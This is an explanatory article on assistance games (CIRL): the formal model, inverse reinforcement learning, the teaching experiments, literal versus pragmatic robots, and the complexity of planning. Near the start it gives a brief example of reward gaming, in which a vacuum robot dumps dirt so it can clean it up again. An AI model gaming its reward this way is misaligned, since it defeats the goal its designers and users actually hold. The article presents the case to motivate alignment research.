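# Assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

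## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to find out what the person wants while it helps. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. The model was first called CIRL, after the paper's title.

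Most work in AI starts from an objective that a designer has written down, and a machine that optimizes a slightly wrong objective can behave absurdly. In a textbook example borrowed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. In an assistance game, the person's goal is still part of the model, but the machine starts with only a set of possible goals and a probability for each. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell described the games as primarily an analytical tool that lets researchers state assumptions about a person and a machine and work out what follows. He did not claim that building today's systems as solutions to such games would make advanced AI safe.

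### Rewards, policies and beliefs

The model extends the standard description of an agent that makes a series of decisions. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for better things. For a person at breakfast, hot coffee might be worth 5, cold coffee 1 and a scorched pot −10. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation, such as "brew if the pot is empty and pour if it is full".

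A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A driver going home faces a similar problem. She picks a turn at each junction, and what she meets next depends on that turn and where she is now, not on how she got there. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Q is the expected discounted total reward from taking a particular action now and following a given policy afterwards.

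In an MDP the agent sees the whole state. An agent that sees only part of it needs a belief, a set of probabilities over what the hidden part might be. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the new observation, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and she reaches for the kettle 90% of the time when she wants tea and 30% of the time when she wants coffee. Once she reaches for the kettle, the probability that she wants tea rises from 50% to 75%.

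A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent never sees the state directly, only observations that depend on it. For example, a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease, and she may order a test just to learn more. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes two facts about POMDPs that matter for assistance. First, an agent can act optimally using only its current belief about the state, without the full record of what it has seen and done. Second, finding the optimal policy is hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

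### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, whereas planning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. For example, a neighbour who walks past two nearby bakeries to reach a third presumably likes something about the third more than she dislikes the extra walk. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe the appeal of IRL as modelling another agent's preferences without specifying a reward function by hand.

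Inferring a reward function from behaviour is ambiguous because many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A neighbour who walks to the bakery might like the bread, the baker or the exercise. One way to handle this is to start with a prior over possible reward functions and update it by Bayes' rule. This requires a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given goal acts. The model has to allow for mistakes, because an observer who assumes people act perfectly will permanently rule out the true goal after a single mistake.

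Most Bayesian versions of IRL therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses better actions more often but not always. If θ stands for what the person wants, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)).

A diner who likes soup best will usually order the soup, sometimes the salad she likes nearly as much, and almost never the dish she hates. The parameter β sets how reliably she chooses what she prefers. With two options worth 2 and 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so her orders reveal nothing about her tastes. As β approaches infinity, her choices approach always picking the best option, or picking evenly among the best if several tie.

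### Two flaws in the obvious plan

IRL suggests that a robot could help a person by watching her, inferring her reward function, and then acting to maximize it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this approach.

A robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own ends up with the wrong goals. It can often learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. It should instead have the coffee ready while the person washes her face. The simple fix is to always make the human's reward the robot's objective, so that learning about that reward only makes the robot better at pursuing it.

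The other flaw is the assumption that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and point out what happens if the pot stays on the heating plate too long. A good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, and try making a cup even if the result is undrinkable. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the person only performs the task and the robot only watches. Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that under IRL, a person cannot use words to describe a goal to a system, and can only show it how she would like it to talk.

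### The formal definition

Both repairs are in the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave. An assistance game is a two-player game with identical payoffs between a human, H, and a robot or assistant, R. Formally it is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩,

in which R, inside the tuple, is the reward function. With a shared kitchen as the illustration, the parts are these:

- S is the set of world states: what is on the stove, what is in the cupboard.
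- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ, so the robot may be able to lift a heavy pan that the human cannot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ fixes one thing the human might want, for example a particular breakfast, and θ stays the same throughout the game.
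- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the shared reward function. The same breakfast earns different rewards under different values of θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters, and both players know it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the reward, and see what the other did. Then T determines the next state and the process repeats. Both players' policies can depend on the whole history of states and actions, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The robot's policy does not take past rewards as input. If it did, the robot might infer θ from the rewards alone, instead of having to learn about it from the human's actions.

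The order of moves varies between papers. In the 2016 definition, both players act at once. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at each step, so the robot can update its belief and respond to her action straight away. She also takes the robot's current belief into account, which she can work out because she knows the prior and has seen everything the robot has seen.

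An optimal policy pair (πᴴ, πᴿ) is one that maximizes

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

the expected discounted sum of rewards. The average runs over every θ that P₀ allows, weighted by its probability, so the pair has to do well across all the goals the human might turn out to have. Because θ is the human's only private information, finding such a pair reduces to solving a POMDP in which θ belongs to the hidden state.

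Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this optimum as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. A real person and a real robot don't coordinate this way in advance. There may also be several optimal pairs. If a raised hand could equally well mean "tea" or "coffee", either convention works, but if the human follows one and the robot follows the other, every order will be wrong. The 2016 paper leaves this coordination problem to later work.

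The relation between the names "assistance game" and "CIRL" has changed over time. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL a subclass of assistance games, the simplest base case, with one person who knows an unchanging goal. On that view, assistance games can also have several people or changing goals. His thesis also calls CIRL the base case. Recent papers tend to use the names as synonyms. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that assistance games first appeared under the name CIRL, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats them as two names for one framework.

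### From part of the environment to player

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the CIRL paper with three others, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly because no one can inspect the reward functions of people and animals. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for the problem. In this work the learner observes an activity without taking part in it.

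In a separate line of research, a 2007 conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled the assistant's problem as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named the model the hidden-goal MDP, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account. At the start of an episode, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the state and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may always choose to do nothing. All rewards are defined from the person's point of view. Fern and colleagues tested the approach with volunteers in two game-like environments, and on predicting which folder a computer user was heading for. In all three, the assistant substantially reduced the user's effort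 with modest computation.

A hidden-goal MDP already has much of what makes up an assistance game: a shared reward, a goal only one side knows, and a helper that acts while it is still uncertain. The two differ in how they model the person. The definition of a hidden-goal MDP includes the person's policy as a fixed ingredient, alongside the transition probabilities. This policy gives a distribution over actions for each state and goal, and it need not be optimal. Because the person reacts to what the assistant does to the world but not to what it believes about her, she is part of the environment from the assistant's side.

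That choice was practical because Fern and colleagues could estimate a person's policy from experience, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational, and then plan around the estimate. They also noted that their framework could use richer models of the user. But a model that holds the person's policy fixed can't address how she ought to act around an assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player who takes the robot into account when choosing her policy, and they describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their model in which θ encodes a goal state.

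The change gives the human a reason to teach. Her action affects the robot's belief about θ, which affects what the robot does next and therefore the reward they share. The value of her action is its immediate reward plus whatever it adds by improving the robot's later help, so a human who maximizes the total will sometimes choose a more informative action over a more efficient one. Teaching and learning follow from the shared reward, without being written into either player's objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is the stated aim.

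Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small numerical example of the effect. A human and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. If the human wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side with equal efficiency. If she wants the other shape, it has to go at the side. Suppose she wants the other shape, the robot initially gives that shape a probability of 1/4, and she puts her block at the side.

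A robot that uses plain IRL and assumes a perfectly rational human expects someone who wants the other shape to always make this move, and someone who wants the L to make it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the other shape is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the robot still considers the L more likely and completes the wrong structure. Putting the block on top would not have helped her, because the robot assumes only someone who wanted the L would do that. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the other shape is below 1/3, no move gets her the shape she wants, and assuming a more rational human does not help.

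Suppose the human now chooses her moves with the robot's inference in mind. When she wants the L, she puts the block on top, which makes her goal clear. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side as a sign that she wants the other shape. The side move has become informative because she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the L. The robot's belief update therefore depends on the human's whole policy, not just on the action it sees. In this example she gives up no reward by teaching the robot, but in other games she has to give up some reward now to leave the robot with a better belief.

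## Paperclips and staples: do people teach when they demonstrate?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated such a sacrifice with a two-move game. A person who wants office supplies moves first and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot moves second and can make 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips.

The reward parameter θ is the value of one paperclip, a number between 0 and 1, and one staple is worth 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.9 cares almost only about paperclips, and a person with θ = 0.5 likes both items equally. A batch of p paperclips and q staples earns

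θp + (1 − θ)q.

The robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. Its mixed batch earns 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of a single item earns between 0 and 90, depending on θ. The person's two items add at most 2 to the total, so her choice matters mainly because the robot learns from it.

### Working out the best demonstration

The game is a case of apprenticeship learning, in which a person first demonstrates (the learning phase) and the robot then acts alone (the deployment phase). It is easiest to solve backward, starting with deployment. During deployment the robot learns nothing more about θ, so it should pick the batch with the highest expected reward under its current belief. Because the reward is linear in θ, that expected reward equals the reward at the mean of the belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, in the deployment phase, the robot does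 best by acting as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief.

Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples spreads its belief evenly between 0 and 1/3. The mean is 1/6, so making 90 staples has an expected reward of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for a mixed batch of 50 paperclips and 50 staples. In general, the robot should make 90 staples when its mean is below 4/9, 90 paperclips when its mean is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

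Suppose a person ignores the robot and makes whatever she values most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert, and standard IRL assumes it. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and has no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly 0.5.

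A robot that expects this behaviour takes two staples to mean that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. Its mean estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. After two paperclips it makes 90 paperclips. After one of each it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. With the robot's policy fixed, the person can work out the total reward from each of her possible moves.

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
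|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is her best move as long as neither of the other totals, 92θ and 92(1 − θ), exceeds 51. The total 92(1 − θ) is at most 51 when θ ≥ 41/92 (about 0.446), and 92θ is at most 51 when θ ≤ 51/92 (about 0.554). She should therefore make one of each anywhere in the interval [41/92, 51/92], whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

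At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples: two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. An expert therefore makes two staples, and the robot then makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at first, but the robot then makes its mixed batch and the total is 51.

This example proves another of the paper's theorems: in some apprenticeship games, expert demonstration is not the person's best response to a robot that learns by assuming expert demonstration. The teaching policy is also stable. A robot that knows about the interval still infers a mean of 0.5 from one of each and about 0.22 from two staples, so it makes the same batches as before and neither player gains by changing.

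The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one the average gain is small. Averaged over all values of θ, expert demonstration earns 69 and the teaching policy earns about 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise the total to about 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of what is lost when the robot doesn't know θ. The gain is concentrated among people who like both items about equally. For someone just above or just below θ = 0.5, teaching raises the total from about 46 to 51.

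Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, rather than ones that earn the most reward. Those users would be breaking the assumption on which the robot's learning depends, but for a good reason.

### Demonstrating a path

The same paper tests the idea in simulation on a larger problem. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random square and has to collect reward alone. Each square's reward depends on its distance from a few landmarks, and θ sets how good or bad each landmark is. Both players know where the landmarks are.

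Exact best responses are expensive to compute here, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation. The simulated teacher picks the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) adds up how much of each landmark's influence the path passes through, so φ(τ) · θ is the reward that the path itself earns. φ_θ is the value of φ(τ) that the robot would expect from a person with reward parameter θ. The second term penalizes paths that would mislead the robot, and η sets the weight of this penalty.

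In one example the grid has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is but little else. The teacher visits both areas, and the robot infers a reward function much closer to the true one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random reward parameters for grids with 3 landmarks and for grids with 10, and ran both kinds of demonstrator on each. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The teacher did better than the expert on regret and on the paper's two other measures of error, by margins far too large to be chance. The teacher's advantage on those two other measures was bigger with 3 landmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that teaching is easier with fewer landmarks.

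A further simulation varied how rational the robot expected the person to be, the quantity β from the previous section. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from watching. At a very high β it expects only perfect paths, and since many reward functions share the same perfect path, the teacher can't show the robot which one is hers. If the robot expects some noise, the teacher can use a detour to convey information about her reward function.

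The teacher in these simulations knows exactly which algorithm the robot runs. The results therefore show that teaching would help, but not whether real people teach at all, or whether they do so in a way a robot can use.

### What people do when someone will learn from them

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people teach when they demonstrate. Their starting point was that a cook who wants dinner handles raw chicken efficiently, while a cook who is teaching a beginner makes a point of washing her hands where the beginner can see. Their model of the teacher builds on earlier work about choosing examples, in which a good example fits the right idea and also rules out the wrong ones. For instance, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both sets of even numbers, but a learner who sees only the first will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

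For demonstrations the model has three layers. A person who is simply doing the task follows the Boltzmann rule. An observer sees the path and works out by Bayes' rule which reward function probably produced it. A person who is showing the task chooses path j for reward function R with probability

P(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α,

so she favours paths that would lead the observer to the right answer, and a higher α makes her more selective.

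The first experiment had 59 usable participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They moved around a grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. Participants in the Do condition earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. Participants in the Show condition earned a bonus based on how well a partner then did on the task. The partner would see their moves but would not know where the reward was.

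A player can reach & by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also look like heading for #, so the model predicts that a teacher will go up first. For both & and %, approaching from one side revealed the goal more clearly. Out of three trials per goal, Show participants approached from that side 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for Do participants. Show participants favored the clearer route even though a partner who watched to the end would have learned the goal anyway. They also swerved more often than Do participants on the way to #, perhaps to make their final approach look more deliberate. The model had not predicted this.

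In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid to reach a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe on each round. Half of them just played. The other half also knew that another person would watch their moves, apply what they learned to a different grid, and earn points that counted towards the participant's own bonus.

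The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth between safe tiles. The Show group returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for the Do group. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm that assumes nobody is teaching, which inferred the true rewards more accurately from the Show paths.

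The two groups won equal numbers of points. Players lost no points for extra steps or for detours over safe tiles, so the experiment shows that people will teach when doing so doesn't lower their score. A different test was needed to show whether they will give up reward to teach, as the person with θ = 0.49 does.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 80 participants crossed grids. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. The jumpers were strong on some rounds, working three times out of four, and weak on others, working one time in four. Players always knew which kind they had. Those in the Show condition also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner watching them could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak.

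Participants in the Show condition made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those in the Do condition, and the odds that any given jump risked a red tile were about 2.7 times as high. People can show how often the tiles work by jumping where it is safe. Aiming a jump at a red tile shows more only if the observer thinks about intentions and realizes that nobody would try it unless she expected the tile to carry her over. A simulated teacher whose audience tracked only physical outcomes made more jumps but did not take the extra risks. So people do accept likely losses in order to teach, at least when an explicit instruction and 50 points give them a reason to.

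### How much the learners gain

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) had new people watch the 464 paths from the coloured-tile experiment, eight from each of 58 demonstrators. Each observer saw one path and judged whether each of the three colours was safe, with money at stake on every answer. Half the observers also read that the demonstrator knew about them and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

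Watching a Show path instead of a Do path multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Knowing that the demonstrator meant to teach multiplied them by 1.14. Both numbers come from a logistic regression and describe odds, although the paper presents them as increases in accuracy. For an observer who would otherwise get 75% of the colours right, watching a Show path raises that to about 82%, and knowing that the demonstrator meant to teach raises it to about 77%.

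The jumper-tile study found a stronger form of the same imbalance. Of 320 observers, those who watched Show rounds had 2.31 times the odds of telling strong jumpers from weak ones. Knowing that the demonstrator was teaching made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that with two possible answers instead of eight, the demonstrations may have been clear enough that interpreting them as teaching added little.

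Interpretation matters more in a 2012 experiment with small children by Butler and Markman, which Ho and colleagues reanalyse. An adult who was tidying up put an unfamiliar block down on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. Four-year-olds later tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had put the block down silently or apparently by accident. Three-year-olds showed no such difference.

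In an assistance game, a robot can benefit because the person teaches, and it can benefit further because it knows she is teaching. In these experiments with adults, most of the gain came from the person's teaching.

### Should the robot assume that people are teaching?

A robot's designer has to assume either that the human is teaching or that she isn't. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption does less damage when it is wrong. A literal human just pursues her goal, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A pedagogic human picks actions that will inform a literal robot. A robot that expects such teaching is pragmatic, though Milli and Dragan call it "pedagogic" too.

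Their example is a robot that knows it may use the pavement and wants to know whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the person was not teaching, the pragmatic robot has become certain from a choice that may have been random, and no later observation can raise the probability above zero.

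The general result needs very little machinery. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human policy H and robot policy R earn together. H₀ is the literal human, and the literal robot R₀ is the best response to her. The pedagogic human H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The pragmatic robot R₁ is the best response to H₁. Then, in any game where both players receive the same payoff,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

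U(H₁, R₁) is at least U(H₁, R₀) because no robot does better than R₁ with a pedagogic human. U(H₁, R₀) is at least U(H₀, R₀) because, by the definition of H₁, teaching a literal robot does no harm. U(H₀, R₀) is at least U(H₀, R₁) because no robot does better than R₀ with a literal human. So a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The proof does not require the human to be rational, only that her attempts to teach a literal robot don't make the result worse.

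The theorem compares two mismatched pairs that differ in both the human and the robot. Part of the literal robot's advantage therefore comes from having a teacher as its partner, and a designer chooses only the robot. With the human held fixed, the pragmatic robot is at least as good with people who teach, and the literal robot is at least as good with people who don't. Which robot has the higher average payoff depends on how many people teach and how much the robots' payoffs differ with each kind of person, and the theorem gives neither. It does show that the literal robot has the better worst case, because both of its payoffs lie between the pragmatic robot's best and worst.

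Evidence from real demonstrations is less favourable to the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan had each robot use the coloured-tile data of Ho and colleagues to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot should have done better in this case, and cognitive scientists had already tuned its model of the teacher to the same data.

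Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the participants told to teach were not doing so. When they fitted both models to each participant, the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were simply playing, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those told to teach. Simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model just 70% of the time cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and hardly affected the literal robot. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. That is their main argument for the literal robot, which seems to cope better with departures from the model that nobody has anticipated.

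### A better prediction can make a worse guess

Milli and Dragan tried a more accurate model of the teacher, one that mixes literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted what people did far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but it did not improve the pragmatic robot's guesses.

They use a small example to explain how this can happen. There are two possible goals, A and B, equally likely in advance, and three possible demonstrations, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The data contain three people with goal A, of whom two chose x₁ and one chose x₂, and six people with goal B, of whom two chose x₂ and four chose x₃. Two models both predict that people with goal A choose x₁ two thirds of the time and x₂ one third of the time. For goal B, Model 1 correctly predicts x₂ one third of the time and x₃ two thirds of the time, while Model 2 reverses these probabilities.

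Model 1 predicts people's choices better, giving the observed choices four times the probability that model 2 does, but model 2 is better for the robot's job of inferring the goal from the choice. Under both models, x₁ reveals goal A and x₃ reveals goal B, so the models differ only over x₂. Under model 1, a person who chooses x₂ is equally likely to have either goal, so the combined probability that the three people who chose it had their actual goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under model 2, a person who chooses x₂ is twice as likely to have goal B as goal A. Two of the three had goal B, so the combined probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.)

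A good fit to human behaviour is therefore not enough to justify a human model. Designers need to test whether a robot using the model recovers the right goal from real people's demonstrations, ideally from people whose data were not used to build it. Milli and Dragan warn that learning objectives from people, which was meant to spare designers from writing down the objective, may only replace that task with the equally hard one of writing down a model of the person.

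Their test used only one grid, eight possible reward functions, one data set and one family of teacher models. Human observers of the same demonstrations did gain a little from knowing that the demonstrator was teaching, and Ho and colleagues report a similar pattern for their simulated observers. But those observers were scored on one colour at a time, while Milli and Dragan's robots had to name the whole reward function. No replication of the comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Some researchers, including Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, still favour a robot that reasons about a human who is teaching, in a line of work that goes back to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017).

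Milli and Dragan suggested keeping the robot simple and making it easier for people to teach. A teacher can choose informative actions only if she has some idea of how the robot learns, and a literal robot is easier to understand than one that reasons about why she acts as she does. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the success of learning from demonstration depended heavily on how accurately the teacher understood the robot's learning process.

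A robot can help people teach it by revealing what it has misunderstood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a user study in which people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee across a table by guiding it with their hands. They knew that the mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. The study compared three kinds of request. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the second, it first carried the mug based on its current understanding of the task, so that the person could see the mistake. In the third, it explained which part of the task it did not understand, and the person focused the demonstration on that part alone.

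## Cooking a meal together: computing the best joint behaviour

The office-supplies game can be solved by hand because the person finishes her demonstration before the robot starts work. When a person and a robot prepare a meal together, each of her moves both advances the meal and gives the robot information about the recipe, and the robot's moves change what she should do next. Finding the best pair of policies then requires a planning algorithm, and the obvious ones are far too slow.

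*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies the problem in a small simulated kitchen. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). In every round, she and the robot each prepare one unit of one ingredient or wait, so each has four actions. Both earn 1 if they finish the recipe she wants and 0 otherwise. She can't tell the robot which recipe that is, a restriction that represents the difficulty people have in specifying their goals.

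### Why two planners are harder than one

A computer can solve an MDP in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Hidden information makes planning harder. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and the exact algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied decentralized POMDPs (Dec-POMDPs), in which several agents share a reward but each sees only its own observations. They proved that solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time, in which the exponent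 itself grows exponentially.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle has a few types of square tile, rules about which types may sit next to each other, and a number n. The question is whether tiles of these types can fill an n × n grid without breaking the rules. In the game, two squares of the grid are picked at random. Each agent learns only one of the squares and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. For example, if both agents get the same square, their tiles must match.

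Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can guarantee never losing a point only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. The game reveals the randomly chosen positions one binary digit at a time, so a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 takes only about 40 steps to play. Yet each agent's policy must specify a tile for more than a million squares.

### A coordinator with a rule for every goal

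An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, so a general Dec-POMDP algorithm would need this enormous amount of computation to solve it. But the only private information is θ, which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploited this with a method from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) takes controllers that share some of their information and replaces them with a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator knows only what every controller knows, and it gives each controller a rule for turning its private information into an action.

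In the kitchen, the coordinator knows what food is ready and what both players have done, but not the recipe. The robot has no private information, so its rule is just an action, such as "make bread". The person knows the recipe, so the coordinator gives her a rule that depends on it, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". If she then makes tomatoes, the coordinator can tell that she wants soup. If the rule is "make meat either way", the coordinator learns nothing about the recipe from her move.

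The coordinator is a single agent with a hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. The hidden state combines the world state and θ, so it has |S| · |Θ| possible values. A kitchen with 100 possible arrangements of food and ten recipes has 1,000 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's private observations, which accumulate with every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator can match any pair of policies in the original game. Therefore, there is an optimal pair in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the person uses these and θ.

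The difficulty moves to the number of actions. A rule for the person has to name one of her |Aᴴ| actions for each of the |Θ| goals, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules. The coordinator pairs each rule with one of the robot's actions, for a total of

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|.

With four actions each and two recipes, the total is 4² × 4 = 64. With ten recipes it is 4¹⁰ × 4 = 4,194,304.

Planning ahead multiplies these numbers. A plan consists of an action for now and a further plan for each thing the person might do next. With 64 actions and four such possibilities, there are 64⁵, or about a billion, two-decision plans, compared with 4⁵ = 1,024 if there were only four actions.

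### Leaving the person's choice to the person

Malik and colleagues removed the rules from the search. They started with value iteration, a standard method that works backward from the end of the game. It builds longer plans from shorter ones and records each plan's value in each hidden state.

Write the hidden state as s = (x, θ), where x is the state of the kitchen. A robot plan σ consists of an action aᴿ for now and a function v, which picks the robot's next plan v(aᴴ) after it sees the person's action aᴴ. Let α_σ(s) be the value of following plan σ from state s. In an ordinary POMDP, with the person's action as the observation, this value satisfies the Bellman equation

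α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′, aᴴ | s, σ) · α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the person's actions aᴴ. The value now is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows.

The trouble lies in the probability P(s′, aᴴ | s, σ). It depends on what the person will do, which depends on how the robot will respond to her, which is part of the plan still under construction. However, the algorithm works backward, so by the time it evaluates σ it already knows the value of every continuation v(aᴴ). The person knows θ and therefore knows s. For each of her actions she can work out

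Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′),

this time summing over s′ alone. A rational person takes the action with the highest Q_H, so the update becomes

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ),

with the maximum taken over aᴴ.

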